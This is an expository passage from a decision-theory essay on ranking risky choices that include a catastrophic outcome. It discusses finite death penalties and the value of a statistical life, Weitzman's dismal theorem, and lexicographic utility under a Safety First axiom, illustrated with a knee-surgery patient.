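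Shakerinava and colleagues put the line as low as it can go, just above o†, and their Safety First axiom makes any lottery with a positive chance of o† worse than every safe lottery. Suppose the patient considers a permanent coma very slightly better than death. The coma then counts as safe, so she must prefer a certain coma to an operation that would restore her completely but has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing her.

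If she moved the line up and classed the coma as unsafe, she would have to be indifferent between coma and death, because all unsafe outcomes are equally bad in this framework. To class both as unsafe and still prefer one to the other, she would need several levels of catastrophe, with a line between each level and the next.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think it can be reasonable to draw a line between outcomes that differ only slightly. They consider a series in which one outcome is satisfactory and the next one down is not. Peter Vallentyne objected that, when the outcomes differ so little, it is irrational to care much about which of them counts as satisfactory. They reply that people judge outcomes by category as well as by comparison. Someone who is guaranteed a satisfactory life may refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one for a small gain, even if the two lives are close. This reply supports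 a line wherever the category itself matters to the person, but it gives less support to a line between $500 and $499 of income, since no ordinary category changes there.

### Vague boundaries

Most such categories have no exact boundary. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz compare the chain argument to the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, because there is no grain whose removal clearly does so. Yet applying this principle repeatedly implies that a single grain is still a heap. Similarly, continuity may seem plausible for every small step because there is no step at which it clearly fails. They conclude that we should reject continuity for small steps as a general principle.

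Other arguments that proceed by small steps may fail for the same reason. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, discusses a series of pleasures, each slightly less intense than the last but twice as long. Thomas says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has greater total intensity. Each pleasure in the series seems to outdo the one before it. If so, a very long, barely noticeable pleasure outdoes an ecstatic one, which is absurd because the long pleasure is never ecstatic. The fault plainly lies in the vagueness of "ecstatic".

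Thomas explains this with supervaluationism, the theory that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise. Every acceptable way of making "ecstatic" precise has a lowest ecstatic intensity, so it is true that a cut-off exists. But different ways put the cut-off in different places, so it is not true of any particular pair of neighbours that the cut-off falls between them. Thomas counts the existence of a cut-off as a drawback, but one that supervaluationists already accept for ordinary words such as "tall". Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that risk can be treated the same way. Continuity then fails somewhere in the series, but it is indeterminate where.

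Stefánsson's restrictions allow the set of catastrophic outcomes to be fuzzy, as long as every outcome from some level upwards is clearly not catastrophic. In the ten-outcome example, suppose that O₁ is clearly unsafe, O₄ and everything above it are clearly safe, and O₂ and O₃ are unclear. Someone with O₅ is offered O₆ with a very small chance of O₂. If O₂ is safe, she should accept once the chance is small enough. If O₂ is unsafe, she should refuse, because a one-step gain is too small to justify the risk. Her preferences don't determine whether O₂ is safe, so completeness fails for this pair of options. A vague line is more plausible than a sharp one, but she still has to accept or refuse the gamble, and either choice treats O₂ as being on one side of the line.

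### Boundaries based on a difference in kind

Drawing the line where outcomes differ in kind would be less arbitrary. For example, each outcome could be scored 1 for life or 0 for death, with that score taking priority over everything else. No series of small losses in comfort or income would then lead from a score of 1 to a score of 0. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that this blocks the chain of small losses, but they think few of the things people care about come in such separate units.

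Even death is not a sharp boundary, because everyone dies eventually and the patient risks only dying early. She could die during the operation, a day later, a month later or after forty years, and these outcomes form their own gradual series. The same is true of extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will eventually die out, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe, and an extinction can be more or less premature.

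Greaves also finds extinction too narrow a category. A nuclear war could leave a few survivors in permanent poverty, and a totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world. A planner who classes only extinction as unsafe has to trade off chances of these outcomes as if they were ordinary losses. Greaves therefore considers a broader definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. A large fraction might be 90%, but Greaves thinks that 50% would also be reasonable and that a vague concept should have a vague definition. A vague definition is sensible for discussion, but using 90% as the boundary in a ranking of lotteries would class a 90% loss as unsafe and an 89% loss as safe.

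Irreversibility would draw a sharper line if some outcomes ruled out recovery entirely, but Greaves argues that recovery may never be strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore what was lost. In one of Greaves's examples, a world dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. Greaves still counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe. A planner who treats an outcome with a 1% chance of recovery as unsafe still has to decide whether to do the same at 2% or 5%.

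Part of this difficulty disappears if outcomes are defined as final results. The takeover is then a lottery with a 99% chance of permanent dictatorship and a 1% chance of recovery, and only permanent dictatorship needs to be classed as unsafe. However, recovery can come after ten years or ten thousand and be more or less complete, so final results also differ by degrees.

A boundary based on permanence can also separate outcomes that are equally bad. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an enormous number of people in the twenty-first century, all of whom suffer terribly. The world returns to normal from 2200. With enough victims, this is as bad as extinction, but it is not permanent. Greaves sees a case for excluding it from the definition, because none of the catastrophes people worry about are like this. A planner who used that definition to rank lotteries would refuse any chance of extinction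 but accept some chance of an equally bad outcome.

The line between safe and unsafe outcomes is easiest to defend when the decision's possible outcomes leave a large gap between the two. Stefánsson allows us to count only outcomes that could actually result from the choice. For the patient, the outcome next to death is then an unimproved knee. That step is large, so requiring continuity for adjacent outcomes assumes the point in dispute, and the chain argument gives her no reason to accept it. If the surgeon then mentions that the operation sometimes causes a stroke, which can be mild or can leave a patient permanently unconscious, the gap begins to close, and the patient has to decide how severe a stroke counts as unsafe.

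## Placing the unsafe outcome on the same scale as the safe ones

If the patient would accept some chance of death in exchange for a better safe outcome, all four axioms can hold for every lottery, including those that might kill her. When they do, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem extends her utilities for safe outcomes to all lotteries and gives death a finite utility. If she keeps the same zero and unit, she only needs to find the penalty u(o†), which takes one comparison.

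### Finding the penalty from one indifference

Let p and q be safe lotteries with p ≻ q. By continuity, q is exactly as good as [α, p] for some α strictly between 0 and 1. Since utility is linear,

u(q) = αu(p) + (1 − α)u(o†),

and so

u(o†) = (u(q) − αu(p)) / (1 − α).

Let p be full recovery, with utility 1, and let q be an injection that brings full recovery in 90% of cases and no change in the rest, with utility 0.9. Suppose the patient finds this injection exactly as good as an operation that brings full recovery with probability 0.9999 and otherwise kills her. Then

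u(o†) = (0.9 − 0.9999) / 0.0001 = −999.

In other words, the drop from full recovery to death is 1,000 times the drop from full recovery to no change.

She can now evaluate any mixed lottery. The surgeon's original operation, with its 1% risk of death, is worth 0.99 − 9.99 = −9. This is far below the 0.4 of physiotherapy, so she should refuse it. In general, the largest risk she should accept to get p instead of q is

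(u(p) − u(q)) / (u(p) − u(o†)).

When p is full recovery, the denominator is 1,000, so she should accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 for a gain of 0.1, and up to 6 in 10,000 for the gain of 0.6 from physiotherapy to full recovery.

She can use this second figure to check her first answer by asking, without doing the calculation, what risk would make the operation exactly as good as physiotherapy. If she says about 6 in 10,000, her answers are consistent. If she says 10 in 10,000, the formula gives (0.4 − 0.999)/0.001 = −599, and no linear utility function fits both answers. She may have misjudged one of the risks, or partial relief may not be worth 0.4 to her. But if, after thinking it over, she still wants the acceptable risk to shrink faster than the gain, she is rejecting independence, and no choice of penalty will represent her preferences.

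### How errors in the stated risk change the penalty

The calculation divides by the risk of death, which is a very small number. Small errors in α therefore make a large difference. With u(p) = 1 and u(q) = 0.9, the penalty depends on her answer as follows:

| Risk of death she accepts | α | u(o†) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | −99 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.9998 | −499 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 | −999 |
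| 1 in 20,000 | 0.99995 | −1,999 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.99999 | −9,999 |

An answer of 0.9998 instead of 0.9999 halves the penalty. An error in the safe utilities has a smaller effect. If the injection's true utility is 0.89, the penalty is −1,099, about 10% larger.

Asking about a large gain also helps here. With a penalty of −999, she would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk to get full recovery instead of no change, and most people have a better feel for 1 in 1,000 than for 1 in 100,000.

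She may not need a precise penalty anyway. Suppose she can only say that the acceptable risk for the gain of 0.1 lies between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000, which puts the penalty between −199 and −1,999. An operation with a 1% risk of death beats physiotherapy only if the penalty is smaller than 59, so she should refuse it whatever the exact figure. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, however, the cut-off is −599, and she has to think harder. (For a fixed list of options, a large enough penalty leads to the same choices as a strict priority for safety.)

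### The value of a statistical life

Economists calibrate the penalty for death in the same way, with money as the safe outcome. Suppose someone would only just accept a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for $100. Set the utility of their present wealth at 0 and count each extra dollar as 1. The formula gives

u(o†) = (0 − 0.99999 × 100) / 0.00001 = −9,999,900,

or about −$10 million. The size of this penalty is called the value of a statistical life.

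The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the term "value of a statistical life" with an example. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

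The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, compared with $9.1 million for 2012. At $14.2 million, a 1-in-100,000 risk of death is valued at $142. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of their analysis. However, Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the agency would stop calculating the economic benefits to human health when it sets air pollution limits.

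These figures come from small risks. EPA says that its rules typically lower a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. For larger risks, the price per unit of risk rises. A utility function used by the economist Martin Weitzman shows how quickly this can happen. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, measures consumption C as a multiple of its present level and gives death a utility of 0. With a standard value for risk aversion, the function is

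U(C) = 1/D − 1/C,

where D is the level of consumption below which a person dies. If the value of a statistical life is 100 times a person's consumption, which Weitzman takes as a rough estimate, D is about 0.01. Someone with this function would want about 11% more consumption to accept a 0.1% risk of death, and about twice as much consumption to accept a 0.5% risk. Above a risk of about 1%, no amount would be enough, although the penalty for death is finite. This is because U(C) can never exceed 1/D, so even unlimited consumption is worth only a little more than what the person already has.

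The value also depends on the kind of risk. In its guidelines for economic analyses, EPA (2024) says that analysts should ideally estimate it for the people a policy affects and the type of risk it reduces, but that they rarely have the time or money to do so. People also pay more to reduce a risk when others benefit. A value estimated from wages in dangerous jobs may therefore be a poor guide to a disaster that kills everyone at once. Multiplying it by the number of deaths gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance of killing a whole city of a million people as for a million people who each face a separate one-in-a-million risk, because the expected number of deaths is one in both cases.

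Weitzman nevertheless applies the idea to civilisation. Let λ be the penalty for its collapse, measured in multiples of present consumption. With the utility function above, society would give up a fraction πλ/(1 + πλ) of its consumption to eliminate a catastrophe of probability π. For a probability of 0.5%, this is 33% if λ is 100, 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if λ is 10,000. Weitzman gives the 83% figure, but thinks we can at best hope to know λ to within about a factor of ten. The method therefore works much better for the patient, who can at least compare her own risks, than for a planner who has to estimate λ for civilisation.

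### Why the penalty cannot be infinite

Setting u(o†) = −∞ would avoid having to find a number, but it makes too many lotteries equal. An operation with a 1% chance of death has expected utility

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞,

and an operation with a 99% chance of death also has expected utility −∞. The patient would have to be indifferent between them. She would also have to be indifferent between two operations with the same 1% risk if one otherwise cured her and the other otherwise did nothing.

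An infinite penalty for death violates independence. She prefers full recovery to death, so independence requires her to keep that preference when each is mixed half and half with death. She should then prefer an even chance of full recovery or death to certain death, but the infinite penalty makes the two equal. Continuity fails too, because no gamble with a chance of death is as good as partial relief.

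The resulting ranking is still complete and transitive, and it satisfies the Safety First axiom. But it doesn't help someone choose when every option carries some risk. Someone who won't accept any chance of death, whatever the gain, but still prefers a 1% chance of death to a 99% chance, has to put safety on a separate scale.

Infinite penalties are easy to introduce by accident. Economists often use the utility function

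U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η),

in which η measures relative risk aversion. When η is greater than 1, U(C) falls to −∞ as consumption approaches zero. William Nordhaus, another economist who works on climate change, objects to this in a draft paper. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines that $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero. With this utility function, society would pay however small the probability, even if it were 10⁻²⁰. The implication is stranger still if the money only reduces the risk. Expected utility is −∞ at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and also at 10⁻²⁰, so society would have no reason to pay anything to get from one to the other.

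### Catastrophes with no worst case

A lottery can have an infinitely negative expected utility even if every outcome has a finite utility. Suppose a reservoir planner considers an endless series of floods, each worse than the last, with utilities −2, −4, −8 and so on. Let S be the lottery that gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each flood contributes −1 to the expected utility, so the sum −1 − 1 − 1 − … decreases without bound.

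S is the St Petersburg game with losses instead of winnings. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits Karl Menger with showing in 1934 that any unbounded utility function allows such a game. When utility has no lower bound, we can find an outcome with utility below −2, another below −4, another below −8 and so on, and give them the same probabilities as the floods.

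The basic theorem avoids this problem because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Its proof replaces outcomes one by one with gambles between the best and the worst. With infinitely many outcomes there may be no worst one, and independence justifies only finitely many replacements. The planner's utilities for floods therefore satisfy all four axioms over finite lotteries, and those axioms do not determine where S belongs.

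To rank S as well, the planner could extend transitivity and independence to infinite lotteries and add a dominance axiom, under which replacing every prize in a lottery with something at least as good never makes the lottery worse, even if there are infinitely many prizes. Together, these axioms imply that utility is bounded, though dominance looks hard to reject.

To see why, let o₀ be the outcome with no flood, which has utility 0, and let M be the lottery ½S + ½o₀, which halves the chance of facing S.

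1. M is worse than any single flood. Replace every flood in M after the Nth with no flood. By dominance, the new lottery is at least as good as M, and it is a finite lottery with utility −N/2. If N is large enough, this is lower than the utility of whichever flood we choose.
2. Every prize in S is therefore better than M. By dominance, S is at least as good as M.
3. But S is worse than no flood. By independence, M is therefore better than S, which contradicts step 2.

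A similar argument rules out utilities with no upper bound. It doesn't assume continuity for infinite lotteries, so the planner can't avoid this conclusion by dropping that assumption. Chichilnisky's *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) describes bounded utility as the standard way to avoid the St Petersburg paradox.

A less drastic response is to restrict the set of lotteries. According to Millner, Kenneth Arrow showed in 1974 that expected utility exists for every lottery with a finite expected payoff if utility is increasing, concave and bounded below. The function C^(1−η)/(1 − η) meets these conditions only when η is less than 1.

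A lower bound also has a drawback. Far enough down the scale, one flood can kill many times more people than another yet have almost the same utility, so the planner would accept almost no extra risk of the smaller flood to avoid the larger one.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Nobody would design a reservoir around a St Petersburg game. Weitzman's dismal theorem is more troubling because the diverging expectation comes from ordinary statistical methods. It concerns how much consumption society should give up today to have one extra unit for certain in the future. If present consumption is 1 and future consumption is C, the answer is

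E[M] = β E[U′(C)] / U′(1),

where β discounts future utility and U′ is marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Relative risk aversion, −CU″(C)/U′(C), stays above some positive number as consumption falls to zero.
- The logarithm of future consumption, Y = ln C, has a distribution whose spread s is unknown.
- Beliefs about s start from a prior proportional to s⁻ᵏ, and society updates them on a finite number n of observations.

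Under these assumptions, E[M] is infinite. Weitzman states the result with a lower bound on consumption that depends on λ, and proves that E[M] goes to infinity as λ does.

Suppose that Y has a normal distribution. If society knew the spread s, extreme losses would be so unlikely that E[M] would be finite. But society has to estimate s from data, so it must average over all the values s might have, including very large ones. The average is a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal but has a fatter tail. For very negative y, its density shrinks only in proportion to |y|^(−(n + k)). With constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility grows as e^(η|y|), which eventually outgrows any power of |y|. More data make the tail thinner, but E[M] is infinite with any finite amount of data.

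The divergence comes from extremely low levels of consumption. For the power-law tail alone, with η = 2 and n + k = 10, the product of probability and marginal utility decreases as consumption falls to about 0.7% of its present level, then rises without limit as consumption falls further. That turning point is below the 1% at which people die in Weitzman's function when λ is 100.

Weitzman anticipates this objection. Putting a floor under consumption replaces infinity with a finite number, and Weitzman does this too, but the answer then depends on where the floor is. For climate change, he assumes a 5% chance that warming will eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it will exceed 20°C, and admits that these are "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". His main point is that ignoring the tail in a cost-benefit analysis needs justification.

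### Replies to the theorem

One reply, which Millner attributes to Horowitz and Lange and to Karp, is that an infinite price for the first unit does little to determine how much to buy. Once society has set aside a guaranteed amount a, future consumption cannot fall below a, so marginal utility cannot exceed U′(a), which is finite. The best amount to set aside is then more than nothing but less than everything.

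Millner answers that no climate policy can guarantee such a transfer. In his model, consumption falls as T^(−γ) when warming T is large, and the probability density of warming falls as T^(−g). Expected utility is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

With g = 2 and the γ of 2 from Nordhaus's climate model, expected utility converges only if η is below 1.5. With Weitzman's later estimate of γ, about 6.7, η has to be below 1.15. Weitzman usually sets η to 2, so expected utility diverges in both cases unless the policy makes the tail thinner.

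Other critics question the assumptions about the tail. Nordhaus uses a simpler model to show that a fat tail is not enough to make expected utility infinite. If the density of consumption near zero is proportional to cᵐ, expected utility is finite whenever η is less than m + 2. It is finite for η = 2.5 and m = 1.5, but not for η = 3.5 and m = 1. Weitzman gets a stronger result by assuming a fat tail for the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total losses much more likely. Millner finds no good reason to think that the unknown climate parameter acts as the spread of that logarithm.

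The evidence on tails is mixed. Nordhaus examined historical consumption collapses in two databases and concluded that their tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. But no collapse of the kind in dispute has ever happened. *Testing the dismal theorem* instead estimated the tail of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of emissions. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem, the third supported it at low discount rates, and previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

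Physical limits on warming might also thin the tail. Millner accepts that they could rule out extreme temperatures by any given date, but points out that consumption would presumably reach zero at some finite temperature. If there is any chance of reaching that temperature, expected utility is −∞ for any η of 1 or more, whatever the shape of the tail.

The most convincing reply concerns the utility function, since a diverging expectation requires a penalty with no limit. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues derived the exact conditions on utility under which a cost-benefit analysis does not depend on assumptions about the tail. Power utility, the function with constant η, fails them. Millner suggests using

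U(C) = −(ν + C/η)^(1−η)

instead, where ν is a positive constant. At zero consumption this function and its slope are both finite, so E[M] is finite too. In Millner's example, with η = 4 and a very fat tail, E[M] changes by a factor of about 10⁸ as ν goes from 0.001 to 1 but hardly depends on ν above that. Millner therefore recommends a value above 1.

That recommendation implies a very small penalty. When ν = 1 and η = 4, λ is about 1.6, meaning that losing all consumption is only 1.6 times as bad as the present value of an extra unit would suggest. To get the λ of 100 that Weitzman takes from studies of individual lives, ν has to be about 0.05, where E[M] still changes steeply with ν. Millner's function removes the infinity, but the answer still depends on the size of the penalty unless we think that losing everything is a fairly modest loss.

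Millner also argues that any bound on utility, however low, makes the choice between policies independent of very improbable outcomes. He relies on Chichilnisky's theorem that if one lottery is strictly better than another and utility is bounded, changing what happens in an event of small enough probability doesn't reverse the ranking. The probability threshold depends on the bound. If utilities run from −999 to 1 and two options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, changes in any event with a probability below 1 in 20,000 can't reverse the ranking. If the lower bound is −1 billion, the probability has to be below about 1 in 20 billion. A 1% chance of catastrophe is far above both thresholds, so it can still determine which option ranks higher.

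For a planner who acts for many people, bounded individual utilities may not keep total utility finite. In another of Millner's examples, everyone has a finite penalty for zero consumption, but the penalties vary across the population with no common limit. A tiny minority of extremely cautious people can then make the sum of utilities −∞ even at a positive level of consumption. The planner could prevent this by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. The four axioms allow this, but it reduces the influence of the most cautious people, and the axioms don't determine how much influence they should have.

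## Giving the unsafe outcome a separate scale that comes first

A patient who refuses every chance of death, however large the gain, can't give death a finite penalty, and an infinite penalty makes all options that risk death equally bad. Instead, she can score each lottery with two numbers, one for safety and one for everything else, and use the second only when two lotteries tie on the first.

Such a ranking is lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary. For pairs of numbers,

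(a₁, a₂) >lex (b₁, b₂) if a₁ > b₁, or if a₁ = b₁ and a₂ > b₂.

In longer lists, the first entry that differs decides the order. *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who ranks gambles by expected utility in a "Big" context that includes human extinction and immortality, and who considers socks and ice cream only to break ties.

### Hausner's theorem

The two-number rule may look like a device invented for the occasion. In 1954, however, Melvin Hausner showed that every ranking has this general form if it satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity. A ranking of lotteries satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if some function u gives each lottery a list of numbers such that

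p ≿ q exactly when u(p) ≥lex u(q),

and u is linear. Here linearity means that each entry in a lottery's list is the probability-weighted average of the same entry for its outcomes. If continuity also holds, one number is enough, and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Linearity is the substantial part of the result. In *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) cite John Chipman's theorem that lexicographically ordered sequences of numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking of any set. Without the independence axiom, though, the numbers in those sequences need not be expected utilities.

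Blume and colleagues also sketch a proof that shows where the levels come from. With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle. Whenever p ≻ q, the arrow from q to p represents an improvement. Independence implies that only an arrow's direction matters, so an improvement remains one if we shorten the arrow or move it elsewhere in the triangle. Independence and transitivity together imply that two improvements add up to an improvement, so no two can point in exactly opposite directions.

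If we draw all the arrows from a single point, some straight line through that point has every arrow on one side of it or along it. The first utility measures how far an arrow's tip is from the line, so no improvement lowers it. Improvements along the line leave the first utility unchanged, and a second utility ranks those. For the patient, the line runs parallel to the edge of safe lotteries, because moving in that direction changes her chances of recovery without changing her chance of death.

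With more outcomes, the argument continues inside the line or plane where the earlier utilities tie. Each level removes at least one dimension, so n outcomes need at most n − 1 levels.

Infinitely many outcomes may need infinitely many levels. For example, an endless series of floods, each infinitely worse than the one before, would need a level for each flood. According to Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, Hausner's axioms guarantee a finite list of levels only when the set of lotteries has finite dimension. Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem too strongly, with a finite list for any set of outcomes. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove a version that allows infinitely many levels and holds for any set of lotteries that contains all its mixtures.

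Fishburn (1971) derived the levels by comparing the gaps between outcomes and sorting them into classes. In the version that McCarthy and colleagues use, one gap is on a higher level than another if even a tiny chance of closing it outweighs an almost certain chance of closing the other. For the patient, the gap between death and an unimproved knee is on a higher level than the gap between an unimproved knee and full recovery.

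The patient has four outcomes, so Hausner's theorem allows up to three levels, and it leaves open which outcomes differ at which level. Nakamura limits the number of levels with a weakened form of continuity. For two levels, the condition is roughly that if continuity fails for three neighbouring outcomes in a descending series, it holds for the next three. This condition doesn't give death a level of its own.

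### The Safety First axiom

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman fix both the number of levels and the place of death with one axiom. Safety First requires that, for all safe lotteries p and q and every ε > 0,

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q.

This makes o† itself (ε = 1) worse than every safe lottery. It also makes the best safe lottery, mixed with a tiny probability ε of o†, worse than the worst safe lottery.

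The axiom rules out continuity for lotteries that include o†. It covers every pair of safe lotteries, but the patient has to consider only one pair, her best safe outcome x and her worst safe outcome z. Suppose she would rather leave her knee as it is than accept a full recovery with any chance of death. Then for all safe lotteries p and q,

[1 − ε, p] ≾ [1 − ε, x] ≺ z ≾ q.

Independence justifies the step on the left, because x is at least as good as p and the risk of death is the same.

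Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, proves a similar reduction for an infinitely good outcome. His argument doesn't require a best or worst ordinary outcome, so it also works when there are infinitely many ordinary outcomes. The same argument applied to o† shows that Safety First holds for all safe lotteries if it holds for every pair of safe outcomes.

The earlier test, which offers recovery one day sooner, is also enough. Under independence, a patient who will not accept any chance of death to recover a day sooner must not accept one for any safe improvement, so Safety First follows.

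Safety First does not, however, rank two lotteries that both carry some risk, so independence has to supply the rest of the ranking.

### The two-number representation

The theorem that Shakerinava and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025 assumes that

- completeness, transitivity and independence hold for all lotteries;
- continuity holds among the safe lotteries;
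- Safety First holds;
- at least two safe outcomes are not equally good.

A ranking meets these conditions if and only if there is a linear utility function u′ for the safe lotteries, with at least two different values, such that the following utilities represent the whole ranking lexicographically:

u(o) = (0, u′(o)) if o is safe, and u(o†) = (−1, 0).

Any outcome exactly as bad as o† also gets (−1, 0).

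The main step of the proof is a lemma about any two lotteries:

[α, p] ≿ [β, q] if and only if α > β, or α = β and p ≿ q.

Suppose α = β. If both are 0, each lottery gives o† for certain, and p and q are the same because, by convention, we write this case with one fixed safe lottery. If both are 1, the lotteries are just p and q. Otherwise, by independence, we can ignore their shared chance of o† and compare p with q.

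Now suppose that α > β. If α = 1, the lottery [α, p] is completely safe and [β, q] is not, so Safety First makes [α, p] better. If α is below 1, both lotteries are risky and Safety First does not apply directly. But we can split the larger risk into two parts:

[β, q] = (1 − α)o† + α[β/α, q].

The total chance of o† on the right is (1 − α) + α(1 − β/α) = 1 − β, as it should be. The other lottery is

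[α, p] = (1 − α)o† + αp.

Both expressions contain the same chance 1 − α of o†, so by independence the two lotteries rank in the same order as p and [β/α, q]. Since p is safe and β/α is below 1, p is strictly better by Safety First. Hence [α, p] ≻ [β, q]. If α < β, the same argument applies with the lotteries exchanged, and the lemma follows.

Suppose one operation has a 0.9% risk of death and another has a 1% risk. If we cancel the 0.9% they share, we are left comparing a safe lottery with one that has a 1-in-991 chance of death.

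Shakerinava and colleagues skip this step in their published proof. Whenever two lotteries have different chances of safety, they cite only Safety First, even if both lotteries are risky. Their theorem is still correct because independence is one of its assumptions. Herzberg had already used independence to prove the corresponding step for infinitely good outcomes.

It remains to find the numbers. The safe lotteries satisfy all four axioms, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives them a linear utility u′. Averaging the pairs for p and o† then gives

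u([α, p]) = α(0, u′(p)) + (1 − α)(−1, 0) = (α − 1, αu′(p)).

The first number is minus the chance of o†, so it is larger for the safer lottery. If two lotteries have the same positive α, their second numbers are αu′(p) and αu′(q), which rank p and q as u′ does. This is the order in the lemma, so u represents the patient's ranking.

For the converse, suppose a ranking has a representation of this form. Lexicographic order is complete and transitive. It also satisfies independence, because multiplying two pairs by the same positive number and adding the same pair to both never changes their order. All safe lotteries have a first number of 0, so u′ alone ranks them, and continuity holds among them. Any lottery with a chance ε of o† has a first number of −ε, which is below 0, so Safety First holds. Since u′ has at least two values, some two safe outcomes are not equally good.

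Here is how the rule ranks three operations, with the utilities of the safe parts on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Operation | Risk of death | u′ of the safe part | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 | (−0.01, 99) |
| B | 0.9% | 10 | (−0.009, 9.91) |
| C | 1% | 50 | (−0.01, 49.5) |

B ranks first because −0.009 is greater than −0.01. A and C tie on the first number, and A ranks above C because its second number is greater. The patient gives up almost the whole difference between the best and the worst result for her knee to lower her risk of death by one in a thousand.

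Similar representations appeared earlier. Blume and colleagues describe Chipman's model of an investor who minimises the probability of ruin and, among portfolios with equal probabilities of ruin, maximises expected wealth. Herzberg proved essentially the same theorem in 2009, but for an outcome infinitely better than the rest, such as salvation in Pascal's wager. In his formula, a lottery that gives the infinitely good outcome with probability p, and otherwise an ordinary lottery y, has utility (p, (1 − p)U(y)). Reversing every preference turns the infinitely good outcome into an infinitely bad one, and changing the signs to match gives (α − 1, αu′(p)).

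### What the second number measures

Shakerinava and colleagues describe the second number as the expected utility given safety, but their formula multiplies that expected utility by the probability of safety. For example, Operation A has an expected utility of 100 if the patient survives, but its second number is 99.

The multiplication is necessary because the conditional expectation is not linear. On the patient's original scale, full recovery has utility 1 and no change has utility 0. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets a certain full recovery or a treatment that kills half of its patients and leaves the rest unchanged. The expected utilities given survival are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. But her overall chance of survival is 0.75, and two thirds of that comes from the branch with a full recovery, so the expected utility of the whole gamble given survival is 2/3. Multiplying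 each conditional expectation by the probability of survival gives 1 for the certain recovery, 0 for the dangerous treatment, and 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 for the whole gamble, which is the average of the first two.

Multiplying the conditional expectation by the chance of safety doesn't change her choices. The second number matters only when two lotteries have the same chance of safety, and multiplying both conditional expectations by the same positive number doesn't change their order. She can break ties with the conditional expectation if she finds it easier to think about, but she can't calculate it for a compound lottery by averaging its values for the parts.

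### Which rescalings leave the ranking unchanged

An ordinary linear utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The two-number utility has more freedom. If (u₁, u₂) represents the patient's ranking, so does

(au₁ + b₁, cu₁ + du₂ + b₂),

where a and d are positive and c, b₁ and b₂ are any numbers. In matrix notation, this is Au + b, where the rows of A are (a, 0) and (c, d). Such a matrix is called lower triangular because the entry above its diagonal is 0. That 0 keeps the second number out of the first, so that no gain in comfort can make up for a loss of safety. In the other direction, we can add any multiple of the first number to the second, because the second matters only when the first numbers are equal, and then both lotteries get the same addition.

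No other pair of linear functions represents the ranking. To see why, let (v₁, v₂) be any pair that does.

1. v₁ has the same value, say k, for every safe lottery. If it were higher for a safe lottery p than for a safe lottery q, it would still be higher after we gave p a small enough chance of o†. Some risky lottery would then beat a safe one, which Safety First forbids.
2. v₁(o†) is below k. It can't be higher, because o† is worse than every safe lottery. If it were equal to k, v₁ would be constant and v₂ alone would represent the ranking, so continuity would hold everywhere. Since v₁ is linear, it follows that v₁ = au₁ + k, where a = k − v₁(o†) is positive.
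3. Among safe lotteries, v₂ is an ordinary linear utility, so it equals du′ + e for some positive d. If we write f for v₂(o†), averaging gives v₂([α, p]) = α(du′(p) + e) + (1 − α)f. This equals du₂ + (e − f)u₁ + e, which has the permitted form with c = e − f.

The second number of o† is therefore arbitrary. Shakerinava and colleagues set it to 0, while Blume and colleagues set it to −1 for ruin in their version of Chipman's example. The patient could set it to 1,000, far above the utility of full recovery, and her ranking would be the same. This means she can't say how many times worse death is than a bad knee, although she could if death had a finite penalty. She also has no value of a statistical life, because no gain on the second scale is worth any increase in the risk of death.

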